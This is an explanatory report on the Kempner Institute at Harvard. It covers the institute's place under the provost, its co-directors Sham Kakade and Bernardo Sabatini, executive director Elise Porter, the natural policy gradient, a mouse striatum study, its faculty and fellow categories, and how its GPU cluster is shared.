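# The Leadership and Structure of Harvard's Kempner Institute

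## What the Kempner Institute is and where it sits in Harvard

The Kempner Institute for the Study of Natural and Artificial Intelligence is a research institute at Harvard University. Its members study how brains and AI systems learn, and look for principles common to both. Priscilla Chan and Mark Zuckerberg, a co-founder of Facebook, pledged $500 million to create it through their philanthropy, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative (CZI), and named it after Zuckerberg's mother, Karen Kempner Zuckerberg, and her parents. When Harvard announced the institute in 2021, it also named Sham Kakade, a computer scientist, and Bernardo Sabatini, a neurobiologist, as co-directors.

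Harvard Magazine's *Chan Zuckerberg Commits $500 Million to Harvard Neuroscience and AI Institute* reported CZI's reasons for joining neuroscience and AI. CZI argues that better AI will need the principles that brains use for fast, flexible reasoning, and that explaining how brains compute will need theories that came out of AI. Sabatini told the magazine that researchers might, for example, add something like the brain's variety of cell types to an artificial neural network, a program built from many simple connected units, and see what changes. They might also test whether a theory of how artificial networks compute holds for living ones.

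Sabatini also gave a social reason for the institute in an interview that accompanied Harvard's announcement, published in *New University-wide institute to integrate natural, artificial intelligence* by Harvard's engineering school (SEAS). Sabatini said that people who study brains and people who study AI rarely talk to each other, and that the institute should train a generation equally versed in both. Kakade put more weight on scale. Only the largest companies could afford much of the research on systems that need large amounts of data, and Kakade wanted academics to be able to work on the same problems with purely scientific questions in mind. Sabatini described the institute as "all dry lab, purely computational", and it would use data from animal studies but run no animal experiments itself.

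CZI and Harvard announced the institute on 7 December 2021. It formally launched on 22 September 2022, according to Harvard Magazine's *Science Surges*, with a symposium at which Chan, Zuckerberg and Harvard's president spoke. Harvard had expected the institute to open by the end of 2022 in the Science and Engineering Complex (SEC), a new building in Boston's Allston neighbourhood. The Kempner Institute's *Timeline* places the opening of that space in the first half of 2024, and news coverage suggests April. *A space for researchers to meet* (2024), in the university's own Harvard Gazette, reports that more than 200 people came on 10 April to see the researchers in their new home. The institute had been working for over a year by then. It started its computing cluster in February 2023, and its first research fellows, graduate fellows and associate faculty took up their appointments later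 that year.

### What an interfaculty initiative is

Harvard classes the Kempner as an "interfaculty initiative". The Office of the Provost uses the term for organisations that draw many faculty from several schools and report either directly to the provost or jointly to the provost and a dean. The provost is Harvard's chief academic officer and works with the president to oversee academic policy across the university. Alan Garber was provost when the institute launched in 2022, and John F. Manning held the post as of June 2026.

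According to *Navigating the Kempner*, the institute's guide for its members, the Kempner is an initiative of the Provost's Office, "is not housed in any one school or department within Harvard", and reports directly to the provost. It therefore does not report to a dean, and it belongs to neither the Faculty of Arts and Sciences (FAS) nor Harvard Medical School (HMS), although both employ people who work in it.

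The arrangement dates from the 1990s and was a response to the unusual independence of Harvard's schools, which people at the university call "tubs", from an old saying that every tub stands on its own bottom. The Harvard Crimson (1996), the student newspaper, described initiatives in five fields: health policy, schooling and children, ethics and the professions, the environment, and mind, brain and behaviour. Dennis Thompson, then associate provost, told the paper that Harvard had only to "build tiny bridges between the tubs". Harvard Magazine's *Getting Centered* (2002) counted a dozen under the provost's office, and the office's current list has nearly thirty, including the Wyss Institute for Biologically Inspired Engineering, the Harvard Stem Cell Institute and the Kempner. At the 2022 launch, Chan recalled that the Mind, Brain, and Behavior initiative had let her study across disciplines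 as an undergraduate.

A school has its own dean, faculty and budget. A department sits inside a school and covers a discipline. According to the Harvard Office of the Provost's *Provost's Statement about the Establishment of Centers*, universities need departments because they change or dissolve very slowly; centres, programmes and institutes exist for problems that departments handle badly, and the university can expand them, shrink them, absorb them into something else or close them as intellectual opportunities shift. The Kempner belongs to this second group. Its large gift gives it a long horizon, but it does not have the legal and academic standing of a department.

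Most Harvard centres sit within one school and answer to its dean, however widely their members collaborate, so they are not interfaculty initiatives. Names don't reliably indicate which centres are, since the provost's list mixes centres, institutes, programmes and initiatives. For example, the Harvard Brain Science Initiative is on the list, while the similarly named Center for Brain Science belongs to FAS. In January 2025 the Kempner Institute's *News* page announced that the computational neuroscientist SueYeon Chung would join both the Kempner and the FAS centre. The two organisations work on closely related subjects but have different reporting lines.

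### The schools around the institute

FAS is the largest division of Harvard and the oldest part of its academic core. According to Harvard FAS's *Overview*, it contains Harvard College (the undergraduate college), all of Harvard's Ph.D. programmes, 40 academic departments and more than 30 centres. The FAS departments of psychology, statistics, and molecular and cellular biology all had members on the institute's first steering committee, the group of professors from several schools that helps guide the institute.

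The Harvard John A. Paulson School of Engineering and Applied Sciences (SEAS) is both a school and a part of FAS. Until the mid-2000s it was a division of FAS. The Harvard Gazette's *Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences votes to change the name* (2006) reports that the faculty voted on 12 December 2006 to recommend making it a "School", partly to help it recruit. The new school stayed within FAS. Its undergraduates would still enrol in Harvard College and its graduate students in the Graduate School of Arts and Sciences.

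Harvard University still lists SEAS on its home page beside FAS and the Medical School, as if the three were equals. For appointments, however, Harvard FAS's *FAS Appointment and Promotion Handbook* still treats the SEAS dean as one of the FAS divisional deans, and SEAS professors follow FAS policies. This is why Harvard announced in 2021 that Kakade would have both a chair at SEAS and a professorship in FAS.

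HMS is fully separate from FAS, with its own dean and departments. Some of these are basic-science departments, whose members do laboratory research rather than treat patients. Sabatini belongs to one of them, the Department of Neurobiology. In the 2021 interview, he said its work ranges from the structure of an ion channel, a protein that lets charged particles through a cell's membrane, to the processes of cognition. The department supplies much of the "natural" half of the Kempner's subject. HMS has no administrative tie to SEAS, and no dean oversees both schools, so the obvious person for a joint project to report to is the provost, in the university's central administration.

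### What the schools keep, and what runs through the provost

The Kempner's independence from the schools is limited because the schools still control most of what makes up an academic career, most clearly professorships. Under Harvard FAS's *Appointment Parameters*, the FAS dean must give final approval to every FAS appointment, and only departments or committees that can offer courses for credit may recommend someone for a faculty teaching post. FAS rules do recognise that some University-wide units appoint their own tenured and tenure-track professors, so an organisation outside the schools is not barred in principle from doing so.

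The Kempner's practice is closer to the ordinary pattern. According to its *Faculty Roles* page, the institute "appoints tenure-track professors", but core faculty hold the institute's title in addition to an academic appointment in a department. The openings on the page are for a professor of computer science and an assistant professor of neurobiology.

Students also earn their degrees through Harvard's schools rather than the institute. Harvard's Ph.D. programmes all belong to the Graduate School of Arts and Sciences, and undergraduates belong to the College. The institute can fund students, teach them and give them access to its computers.

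The Kempner's reporting line to the provost matters most for its budget. *Managing Harvard* (Harvard Magazine, 2007) describes the traditional arrangement for the schools. The central administration approves each school's budget, and deans must raise most of their own revenue and balance their budgets, but they have wide freedom over curricula, research priorities and staff. This arrangement still affects life at Harvard. *FAS Could Save Roughly $20 Million Annually After Staff Cuts* (Gerstein and Mahajan, 2026) reported that FAS had laid off staff and grouped its academic units into clusters with shared administration, partly to reduce a $365 million deficit. The FAS dean, Hopi Hoekstra, had to defend the plan before the FAS faculty. The Kempner is outside the FAS budget, but a Kempner professor with a chair in an FAS department could still be affected by the cuts there, regardless of the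 institute's own finances.

The Office of the President and Provost Finance and Administration is probably the institute's closest equivalent to a dean's finance office. According to the Harvard Office of the Provost's *Offices and Affiliates*, its duties include annual budgets, multi-year plans, accounting, compliance and the stewardship of funds. It also reviews how units are organised and approves staff positions, about 1,200 across all the units it serves. These include 12 "central" interfaculty and other initiatives and more than 20 "school-based" interfaculty ones. The page doesn't list the members of either group, but the Kempner is probably in the first, because it reports to the provost alone and sits in no school. If so, it would need approval from the provost's administrators to hire another engineer, while a centre inside SEAS would ask the SEAS dean.

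The provost's office describes its general role toward such initiatives as "seed funding and oversight". Oversight is the more important part for the Kempner Institute, which has less need of seed funding because it began with $500 million in outside money. It is less clear what that oversight involves from year to year. The office's public descriptions cover who reports to whom and who handles the accounts, but they don't include a schedule of reviews or a list of decisions reserved for the provost.

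### The building and the school

The institute's address can easily obscure its place in the university. The Harvard Crimson (2021) put the institute at SEAS in both the headline and the article of its first report of the gift. On 8 December 2021, the day after the announcement, the paper published a correction to say that the Kempner would be "a University-wide institute housed at the Science and Engineering Complex".

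Under the corrected version, the institute answers to the provost, and the deans of SEAS and FAS have authority over the professors they employ but not over the institute itself. If the institute were part of SEAS, as the first version said, it would answer to the SEAS dean, and its appointments would go to the FAS dean for final approval because SEAS is part of FAS. The mistake was understandable, since SEAS uses the complex as its Allston home, Kakade was about to join its faculty, and it carried the announcement on its website. But the same kind of evidence would place the institute in the Medical School, where Sabatini has held a post since 2001.

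The institute occupies the sixth floor of the complex. Visitors in April 2024 saw glass-walled corridors, rooms full of whiteboards and monitors, and an atrium. Elise Porter, the executive director at the time, told them that her team had designed the shared spaces to encourage collaboration between disciplines. The institute calls the floor its hub and says it supports faculty and students across the university who work elsewhere. The institute's main computing cluster is off-site, at the Massachusetts Green High Performance Computing Center.

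## The co-directors and the executive director

Three people lead the institute under the provost. Sham Kakade and Bernardo Sabatini have been co-directors since Harvard announced the institute in December 2021, and Elise Porter has been executive director since August 2022. The Kempner Institute's *Annual Report* (2025), published that December, lists all three with those titles. The institute's headlines from May to August 2026 mention no change of leadership, and no news of one had appeared by 30 November, when the Kempner Institute (2026) announced a new round of research grants.

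### Sham Kakade

Kakade came to machine learning through physics and neuroscience. According to his *Sham M. Kakade Bio*, he studied physics at Caltech, where he worked on quantum computing with John Preskill, and earned a Ph.D. in computational neuroscience under Peter Dayan at University College London's Gatsby Unit. He later held posts at the Toyota Technological Institute at Chicago, the Wharton School, Microsoft Research and the University of Washington, which he left for Harvard in early 2022.

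Sham Kakade's first Harvard appointment was as Gordon McKay Professor of Computer Science and Statistics at the School of Engineering and Applied Sciences (SEAS), with a professorship in the Faculty of Arts and Sciences. By August 2026, his Kempner Institute page listed him as Rampell Family Professor of Computer Science and Professor of Statistics. His SEAS page still gave the older title in May 2026, but it is probably out of date, since Kakade's own biography also lists the Rampell chair.

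In much of his work, he proves results about learning algorithms, such as how many attempts a program needs before it performs well. In 2020 the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) gave him its Test of Time Award for work on bandit problems, in which a program chooses repeatedly among options whose rewards it has to discover.

### The natural policy gradient

Kakade made one of his best-known contributions to reinforcement learning as a doctoral student. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions, receives rewards and adjusts its behaviour to earn more. The program's policy, π(a|s), is the probability that it takes action a in state s. A list of adjustable numbers, the parameters θ, determines those probabilities.

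Let J(θ) be the total reward that the policy can expect. Its gradient, ∇J(θ), shows how quickly the reward would rise with a small increase in each parameter. The ordinary method adds a multiple of this gradient to θ, with a step size η:

θ ← θ + η ∇J(θ)

The trouble is that a step of a given length in the parameters has no fixed meaning for behaviour. It may leave the program's choices almost unchanged or overturn them, depending on how the programmer wrote the policy. In Kakade's *A Natural Policy Gradient* (2001), the solution was to measure a step by how much it changes the policy itself. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) sets out the mathematics, which gives this update:

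θ ← θ + η F(θ)⁻¹ ∇J(θ)

F(θ) = E[∇log π(a|s) ∇log π(a|s)ᵀ]

Here F(θ) is the Fisher information matrix. The vector ∇log π(a|s) measures how sensitive an action's probability is to each parameter, and ᵀ turns this column into a row, so the product is a square matrix. E averages over the states the policy visits and the actions it takes there. F is large in directions where a small change in the parameters alters behaviour a lot. Multiplying by its inverse, F(θ)⁻¹, therefore shortens the step in those directions and lengthens it in directions where behaviour hardly responds.

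For example, suppose there is one state and two actions, where the first action gives a reward of 1 and the second gives 0. A single parameter θ sets the probability of the first action, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The ordinary gradient is p(1 − p). If the program starts with p = 0.01, the gradient is about 0.0099, so θ barely moves even though the program makes the wrong choice 99% of the time. F is also p(1 − p), so the natural gradient is exactly 1. Rescaling the parameter also doesn't change how far a natural step moves the policy. If the programmer wrote θ as 2φ and adjusted φ with the same η, an ordinary step would move θ four times as far as before, while a natural step would move it the same distance.

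Kakade reported large improvements on simple test problems and on the game Tetris. Much later, Agarwal, Kakade and colleagues (2019) made a stronger theoretical case in *On the Theory of Policy Gradient Methods*. They studied policies with a separate parameter for every pair of state and action, and assumed that the program can compute the gradient exactly. Under these assumptions, the natural method comes within ε of the best achievable reward after at most 2/((1 − γ)²ε) updates, where γ, a number below 1, sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the limit is 2,000 updates, whether the problem has ten states or ten million. For the ordinary gradient with the same kind of policy, they proved only that it eventually comes that close.

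Real programs have to estimate the gradient from experience. F has a row and a column for every parameter, so it is enormous for a large neural network, and practical versions find the direction of the step without writing out the matrix. Two later algorithms, TRPO and PPO, adapted the approach to deep neural networks.

### Bernardo Sabatini

Sabatini has taught at HMS since 2001. In 2008 he became an investigator of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private research funder that supports selected scientists at their own universities. He holds the Alice and Rodman W. Moorhead III chair in neurobiology, as he did when the institute launched in September 2022. Harvard Magazine reported in 2021 that his laboratory studies how connections between neurons change as animals learn, and how faults in those connections contribute to disorders such as Parkinson's and Alzheimer's.

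A recent paper from the laboratory is about the striatum, the main entry point to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. Animals need the striatum to adapt their behaviour, but earlier studies often relied on permanent damage to it, which cannot separate its role in learning from its role in remembering. In *Striatum supports fast learning but not memory recall*, Reinhold, Iadarola and colleagues (2025) instead switched off a small part of the striatum for one second at a time.

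They used optogenetics, a technique that makes chosen neurons respond to light. Hungry mice first learned to reach for food pellets in a dark box, with no sign of when one was there. The researchers then added a cue, a quarter-second pulse of blue light that activated neurons running from the visual cortex to the striatum. A pellet was within reach on 90% of trials. After 20 days the mice reached more than four times as often just after the cue as before it. With a separate red light, the researchers could suppress more than 85% of the firing of the region's output neurons.

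In trained mice, suppressing the region around the time of the cue did not affect how often they reached or how well they grasped the food. In mice that were still learning, the same suppression at every cue for 20 days almost stopped them from learning. The researchers scored learning by how much more likely a reach was just after the cue than just before. The score rose by 0.77 in seven control mice but by 0.12 in the nine mice with suppression, which began to improve once the red light stopped.

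The timing of the suppression also mattered. Mice that had just won a pellet by reaching on cue were more likely to reach on cue in the next trial. Suppression during the reach or immediately after it removed this improvement, while suppression that ended before the reach did not. Dopamine, a chemical neurons use to send signals, rose in the region after a successful reach and dipped after a failed one.

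The evidence that the region is necessary for this kind of learning is strong, because learning stopped when the researchers suppressed the region. The dopamine evidence is weaker, because they only measured dopamine. Some firing also continued during the suppression, and Reinhold and colleagues accept that it might have been enough for trained mice to remember the task. They think the mice more likely used another pathway, and a drug that reduced activity in the superior colliculus, a visual and motor area in the midbrain, disrupted reaching on cue.

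### Learning from reward in brains and programs

Reinhold and colleagues interpret their results through reinforcement learning, the theory that Kakade's early work helped to develop. A mouse that succeeded after a cue made more cued reaches, while one that succeeded without a cue made more uncued ones. A policy gradient likewise uses outcomes to adjust the probability of an action in the state where it was taken. There is also a loose parallel between the trained mice, which could perform without the brain region they had needed for learning, and a trained program, which can run without the calculations that trained it.

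The link is older than the institute, since Kakade wrote the 2001 paper at a neuroscience unit. But the link is only between the problems the two papers study. The mouse study is not evidence that brains use Kakade's algorithm, because Reinhold and colleagues did not test whether the striatum rescales its updates in a similar way, as the algorithm does with the Fisher matrix.

In another study, Sabatini's laboratory found that experience can quickly switch some connections onto the lateral habenula, a region that influences dopamine neurons, between exciting and inhibiting their targets. In its 2025 report, the Kempner Institute also likens this to training an artificial network, which can turn a positive connection into a negative one.

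### The 2021 plan and later work

In Harvard SEAS's 2021 joint interview, Sabatini described a purely computational institute but did not directly explain the choice. The rest of his answer suggests that this was because the institute wanted to learn from any organism, other laboratories already produced data, and a grant programme could pay for missing data. The mouse experiments have stayed outside the institute. Reinhold and colleagues worked at HMS, and their paper lists HMS and HHMI as their affiliations, although the institute includes the study in its annual report.

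Both directors argued that money for more professors would not be enough. Kakade said that academics are limited by their grants and struggle to get enough computing power. He thought universities were good at producing ideas and companies at making them work, and he wanted the institute to do some of both. It would be smaller than the biggest companies but able to study large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Sabatini said, "You want the only limitation to be ideas," and wanted professional engineers on the staff to turn researchers' ideas into code.

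Kakade's plenary talk at ICML in July 2026 is a good example of the research they had in mind. Lang (2026) reported in *Kempner Institute Co-Director’s ICML Plenary Showcases Broad Science-of-Pretraining Effort* that the talk concerned pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns from a large body of text. Kempner researchers replaced the complicated mathematics of a real training run with a quadratic model, a simplified version they could solve exactly. They used it to predict the effects of choices such as how many examples to process before each update. They checked the predictions on the institute's own cluster and found that they still held as the models and datasets grew.

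Kakade told Lang that optimisation theory had long produced bounds that were "reassuring, but rarely predictive", whereas the new model forecast which training run would perform best and by how much. The 2,000-update guarantee above is a bound of the older kind. Access to a large cluster lets Kakade's group test theory against training runs that few academics could afford, which supports the case he made in 2021. But Lang's article is the institute's own publicity and does not give the size of the models or the errors in the forecasts.

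The talk was about language models and had little to do with brains. According to the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Science, Tech, and AI Leaders Convene to Launch Kempner Institute*, Sabatini had set a different test at the 2022 launch. Success would mean mathematical theories of how brains compute and learn, specific enough to test and useful enough to begin explaining conditions such as schizophrenia, dyslexia or autism. The striatum study narrows down what such a theory must explain but does not supply one.

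Early on, the directors also told Harvard Magazine that they would define ten "grand challenges" in the study of intelligence after assembling a community of researchers. The 2025 report instead groups the institute's research under three themes: innovation in AI, the science of AI, and AI and the brain.

None of those themes is ethics, which Kakade had discussed in his 2021 interview. He said the institute would concentrate on scientific knowledge rather than on deploying technology, would work "within ethical frameworks", and would consult scholars and policymakers at Harvard and elsewhere. He did not name a committee, a review process or any research the institute would refuse to do. The 2025 report describes work on interpretability, the study of what happens inside AI models, which could help people judge whether a system is safe. But this work does not show how the institute handles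 ethical questions about its own projects.

### Elise Porter

Porter, the institute's first executive director, arrived a month before the formal launch. According to the Kempner Institute's *Elise Porter* page, she previously held leadership positions in Harvard's affiliated hospitals, where she worked with clinical and research faculty. She has an MBA from Simmons College and an MA from Boston College.

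Her experience suits the administrative side of a large research institute. She has managed annual operating budgets of at least $10 million and research budgets of at least $1 million, and has built teams to support research and teaching. CZI's gift averages about $33 million a year over 15 years, so she was probably already familiar with finances on the Kempner's scale. Her profile does not list her duties at the Kempner, and the clearest example of her work there is her team's design of the shared spaces in Allston.

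### How the three divide the work

The titles suggest that the two professors set the scientific direction and Porter runs the organisation, a common arrangement in university institutes. The institute's profiles of Kakade and Porter do not explicitly describe this division, and they do not state whether Porter reports to the co-directors, the provost's office or both.

It is also unclear whether the co-directors have separate responsibilities. They could divide the work by field, with Kakade overseeing AI research and Sabatini neuroscience, but either could plausibly oversee work in the other's field. Kakade has a doctorate in neuroscience. In the 2021 interview, Sabatini answered the question about hardware, explaining that the institute would buy graphics processors and use cloud computing, and he also described the plans for engineers.

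When Harvard announced the two co-directors, it did not say who had chosen them or how long they would serve. Both had held the post for nearly five years by November 2026, so any fixed term must be at least that long or renewable. Harvard has not said publicly how it would replace one of them, or whether the two posts must go to one AI researcher and one neuroscientist.

The announcement does not explain how the co-directors settle disagreements, such as over whether to spend money on a language-model project or on data from animal studies. It also does not give the steering committee power to break a tie. If Kakade and Sabatini could not agree, the provost would be the most likely person to decide, because the two do not share a dean.

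## Faculty, fellows and engineering staff

Most professors with a Kempner title work mainly for another part of Harvard. Their title determines whether they have a lab at the institute, how they get computing time and what the institute expects in return.

According to the Kempner Institute's *Research Community* page, Institute Investigators are core faculty who hold joint appointments in the institute and one of Harvard's schools and have their offices and research labs inside the institute. Associate faculty have full-time posts in a Harvard department and also hold three-year appointments at the institute. Affiliates are Harvard faculty whose research overlaps with the institute's and who take an active part in its community.

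The table below adds the terms in the Kempner Institute's *Associate Faculty Application* and the computing rules that the Kempner Institute (2023) approved in September. The institute said it would revise these working rules, so some details may have changed.

| | Institute Investigator | Associate faculty | Affiliate faculty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employer | Harvard, through a joint post in the institute and a school | Harvard, through a full-time post in a department | Their own school or an affiliated hospital |
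| Length | Tenure-track; no separate institute term announced | Three years from 1 July, renewable | No fixed term announced |
| Funding | The founding gift pays for new posts | Computing and engineering support, possibly money as well | None announced with the title |
| Lab space | Office and lab in the institute | Lab stays in the home department | Lab stays where it was |
| Computing | Regular share for the lab | Regular share for Kempner-related projects | On request, for a specific project |
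| Duties | Lead a research programme | Committees, teaching, mentoring, events, annual report | Active part in the community |
| Selection | Search with a department | Application in a yearly round | Application at any time |

### Investigators and the ten posts

Kanaka Rajan, a computational neuroscientist, was the first professor the institute hired. Rajan became an Investigator in September 2023 and, according to an announcement that the Lifeboat Foundation reposted, joined the Department of Neurobiology at Harvard Medical School.

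A joint post can affect which computers a lab may use. FAS Research Computing (FASRC) runs a large shared cluster for Harvard researchers and hosts the Kempner's machines. According to FASRC's *Kempner Institute Partitions*, Kempner groups whose leader works at HMS cannot send ordinary jobs to the rest of the shared cluster. If FASRC counts Rajan as an HMS professor, Rajan's group can use only the Kempner's processors, while an Investigator in SEAS can use both.

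When Harvard announced the institute in 2021, it promised ten new faculty posts. In its May 2026 timeline, the Kempner Institute listed six Investigators: Rajan; Kianté Brantley, who joined in 2024; SueYeon Chung and Yilun Du, who joined in 2025; and Michael Albergo and Qianqian Wang, whom it expected to join that July. In November 2026 it was still advertising the posts in computer science and neurobiology, which would bring the total to eight if both were filled.

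Kakade might also count towards the ten, because Harvard recruited him from outside to lead the institute. That would make seven so far, and nine after the two searches. Sabatini is less likely to count, since he was already at HMS. With or without Kakade, Harvard had not filled all ten posts five years after it promised them.

The institute hires Investigators jointly with other parts of the university. In autumn 2023 it was running at least four such searches. The job notice for its search with the Center for Brain Science listed three others, including one with psychology and one with computer science. Candidates for the Brain Science search were asked for three letters of recommendation, at least one of them from someone who had not been their adviser.

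The institute and a partner department must agree on each hire, which may be one reason hiring has been slow. The psychology search does not seem to have produced an Investigator. The institute describes the six Investigators as computer scientists, computational neuroscientists and, in Albergo's case, a computational physicist.

### Associate faculty

Nada Amin and Sitan Chen became associate faculty members on 1 July 2026 (John, 2026, *Nada Amin, Sitan Chen Appointed Kempner Institute Associate Faculty Members*). Both keep their computer science posts at SEAS, where Amin is an associate professor and Chen an assistant professor. Amin combines language models with program verifiers, tools that check whether software is correct. Chen studies the mathematics of generative AI, including diffusion models, which produce an output by refining it in many small steps.

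Amin had already been an affiliate and had won one of the institute's computing awards. The institute strongly encourages applicants to have worked with its members or taken part in its programmes. Applicants must be assistant, associate or full professors with the right to lead research at a Harvard school. Harvard must also pay them and manage their research, although the institute makes an exception for people whom the Howard Hughes Medical Institute pays directly. Professors whose appointments or research are in hospitals cannot apply.

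Associates mainly benefit from a significant share of the institute's computing power, along with help from its scientists and engineers. In return, they may select students and fellows, interview candidates for faculty posts, teach workshops or meet donors. Nobody has to do all of these, but the institute expects everyone to attend faculty meetings and the annual retreat. By 1 August each year, associates must submit a report of up to three pages on how they used the cluster and what they produced. The institute pauses computing access for anyone who misses the deadline.

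For example, Patrick Slade, a bioengineer at SEAS, hosts seminar speakers and mentors undergraduates, and Marinka Zitnik, who works in biomedical informatics at HMS, sits on the committee that governs the cluster (John, 2025, *Community Spotlight*).

It is less clear whether associates still receive money. The Kempner Institute (2023) announced "three-year funded terms" for Zitnik, Boaz Barak, Samuel Gershman and Susan Murphy. The current application terms mention computing and engineering support but no salary or grant.

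The first group had eight members. The institute then added Slade and David Alvarez-Melis (Kempner Institute, 2024), and it appointed Venkatesh Murthy and Stephanie Gil in June 2025 (Kempner Institute, *Community News*). Amin and Chen brought the total to 14. John reported 12 associates before they arrived, which equals the number of earlier appointments, so the first eight probably all renewed when their terms ended in summer 2026.

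### Affiliates

The Kempner Institute's *Affiliate Faculty* page listed 57 people in August 2026. The first school in each person's entry was HMS for 29 of them, FAS for 11, SEAS for 11, the Business School for three, the dental school for two and the Law School for one. Ten of the 29 HMS entries also listed a hospital. HMS probably has so many affiliates partly because of the rule against hospital-based associates, which may make affiliation the closest tie open to some of its professors.

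George Alvarez, a professor of neuroscience in the FAS psychology department, is a typical affiliate in most respects. Under the 2023 rules, Alvarez would have to request use of the cluster for a specific project, and would also have to help pay for the hardware or the engineers' salaries to get support from the institute's engineers. But Alvarez was also the institute's visiting scholar in spring 2025, so an affiliate can be more involved than the title suggests.

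### Fields and departments

Computer science is the best represented field. Brantley and Du are assistant professors of computer science at SEAS, and Barak, Alvarez-Melis, Amin and Chen are associates from the same field. The institute also describes Wang as a computer scientist, but its timeline does not give Wang's department.

The people who study brains and behaviour are spread across more departments. Rajan is in neurobiology at HMS. Murthy is a professor of molecular and cellular biology in FAS, according to The American Bazaar, and directs the FAS Center for Brain Science. Gershman and another associate, Talia Konkle, are in the FAS psychology department.

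Statistics is less represented. Kakade and Murphy are both professors of statistics and computer science. Two affiliates, Samuel Kou and Kosuke Imai, are professors of statistics, and Imai is also a professor of government. The institute describes none of its six Investigators as a statistician.

Several people at the institute trained as physicists, but they do not necessarily work in the physics department. Chung does, with a main faculty post as an assistant professor of physics in FAS and a joint appointment in applied mathematics at SEAS, according to the Harvard Gazette's *Leading computational neuroscientist to join Kempner Institute, Center for Brain Science*. When it announced the appointment, the Kempner Institute noted that Chung studied physics and mathematics at Cornell before a Harvard doctorate in applied physics.

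Chung's doctoral supervisor, Haim Sompolinsky, was among the institute's first associates, according to Harvard University (2023). He is a theoretical physicist who works on the brain. Steigman (2026) reported in *The Hebrew University of Jerusalem Congratulates Prof Haim Sompolinsky* that he shared that year's Dirac Medal, a major prize in the field. Kakade also has a physics degree, but his chairs are in other subjects. None of the 57 affiliates listed a post in the physics department.

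### Fellows and students

Research fellows are postdoctoral scientists who choose their own research questions. The Kempner Institute (2023) appointed the first eight for up to three years, with a salary, research funds and office space. Konkle told John that the fellows brought expertise that the psychology lab could not normally have recruited. According to the Kempner Institute's *Alumni* page, David Brandfonbrener and Eran Malach have since gone to Meta and Apple, and Jennifer Hu has become an assistant professor at Johns Hopkins University.

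In 2026 the institute advertised a second kind of postdoctoral job, with less independence. According to the Kempner Institute's *Postdoctoral AI Researchers* page, these postdocs join large team projects that need a lot of computing. Appointments last one year and can be renewed for up to three years in total, with an expected salary of $100,000. The three openings had a planned start in October 2026. One was in protein and cell biology, somewhat outside the institute's original focus on brains and AI.

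Graduate fellows are Ph.D. students in departments across Harvard who work with a mentor from the Kempner faculty. The institute funds them until the end of their fourth year. It chose 16 more in July 2026, bringing the total to 63 (John, 2026, *Kempner Institute Announces Recipients of 2026 Graduate Fellowships*). Six of the new fellows study computer science, five study neuroscience, and the other five are in applied mathematics, mathematics and two biology programmes.

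The institute also takes recent college graduates who want more preparation before they apply for a Ph.D. These post-baccalaureate scholars take courses and do research with a mentor for two years. They do not earn a degree, and the institute runs the programme with Harvard's graduate school, according to the Kempner Institute's *Post-Baccalaureate Program* page. Five scholars received fully funded places in 2026 (John, 2026, *Announcing 2026 Kempner Post-Baccalaureate Scholars*). Maceo Richards, an earlier scholar, became a graduate fellow that year as a Ph.D. student in neuroscience.

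### Engineers and administrative staff

The institute now employs the kind of engineers that Sabatini wanted in 2021. Its Research and Engineering Team includes research scientists, software engineers, data architects and technical project managers. They build tools, train people to use the cluster and help write and check code. Under the 2023 rules, the institute's research computing staff also review jobs on the cluster to find those that waste capacity.

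The Kempner Institute says it has separate teams for education, computing, finance and communications. Denise Yoon is associate director for educational programmes. The institute describes what its engineering and administrative teams do, but not how many people work on them.

Engineers with these skills can also work in industry. Ben Sabath, a data architect at the institute in 2024–25, now works on high-performance computing at Microsoft AI.

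### The computing cluster

The cluster opened in February 2023 with 144 GPUs, the graphics processors used to train AI models. That October, the Kempner Institute (2023) announced it had bought 384 more. It estimated that the original machines could train a language model with 7 billion parameters in about six weeks, and the larger cluster could do it in less than one week.

In March 2026 the institute announced another 616 GPUs, for a total of 1,144. The additions were 424 Nvidia H200 chips for the largest training runs and 192 RTX Pro 6000 chips, which also suit physics and optical simulations. John (2026), in *Massive Increase of Computing Power for Kempner Institute at Harvard*, reported that the upgrade would be complete that spring. Porter told John that most institutions would have to stop other work for months to run one very large project. The Kempner could give such a project nearly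 400 H200s while smaller projects continued on the other chips.

The Kempner Institute's *Kempner AI Cluster* page lists a theoretical peak of 1.8 exaFLOPS, or 1.8 billion billion calculations a second. This figure is for BF16, a low-precision number format common in AI, so it can't be compared with the speeds in the TOP500 list of supercomputers, which uses a more precise format. The smaller cluster ranked 85th on that list in November 2024.

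The institute and FASRC share the work of running the cluster. FASRC hosts the machines on its system, but only the institute can decide who uses them. Max Shad, the institute's senior director of AI/ML research engineering, led the design of the 2026 expansion. Jonathan Frankle, an affiliate, helped shape the cluster's early direction. Under the 2023 rules, the Kempner Cluster Committee adjusts each group's share and makes the final decision on requests to reserve GPUs.

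The institute divides ordinary use of its computing cluster through a system called fairshare. Each group is entitled to a proportion of the cluster, averaged over several months. If two labs have equal shares and one has recently used far more than the other, the lab that has used less gets priority for its next job. The heavier user can still run large jobs when there is spare capacity. The Kempner Institute's *Governance & Fairshare* page still described this system in September 2026.

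In 2023, professors and their labs had 80% of the cluster, graduate fellows had 12% and research fellows had 8%. Each group divided its share equally among its members, so the eight research fellows had 1% each. If the same percentages applied to 1,144 GPUs, the 63 graduate fellows would average about two GPUs each. The labs of the two directors, six Investigators and 14 associates would average about 42 each, before any use by affiliates.

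The actual shares are probably different now, because FASRC lists separate pools for undergraduates and some HMS researchers, neither of which had its own share in 2023. The 2023 rules gave whole labs access, but FASRC now says lab members need the institute's approval before they can run jobs.

According to the Kempner Institute's *Access by FASRC Users* page, anyone on FASRC's main cluster can run jobs on the institute's idle GPUs, but the system interrupts those jobs when a Kempner user needs the GPUs.

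Professors with a Kempner title can also help pay for the cluster's yearly equipment purchase. Under the 2023 rules, someone who pays 5% of the cost gets a credit for 5% of the new computing power, but does not move to the front of the queue. The equipment stays at Harvard if that person leaves.

The institute buys most of the hardware, but the schools pay much of the cost of running it. FASRC usually charges operating costs to the school where a user has their main academic appointment, so SEAS normally pays when one of its professors trains a model on the Kempner's cluster. The institute covers these costs only for people with no other academic home at Harvard, such as its research fellows.

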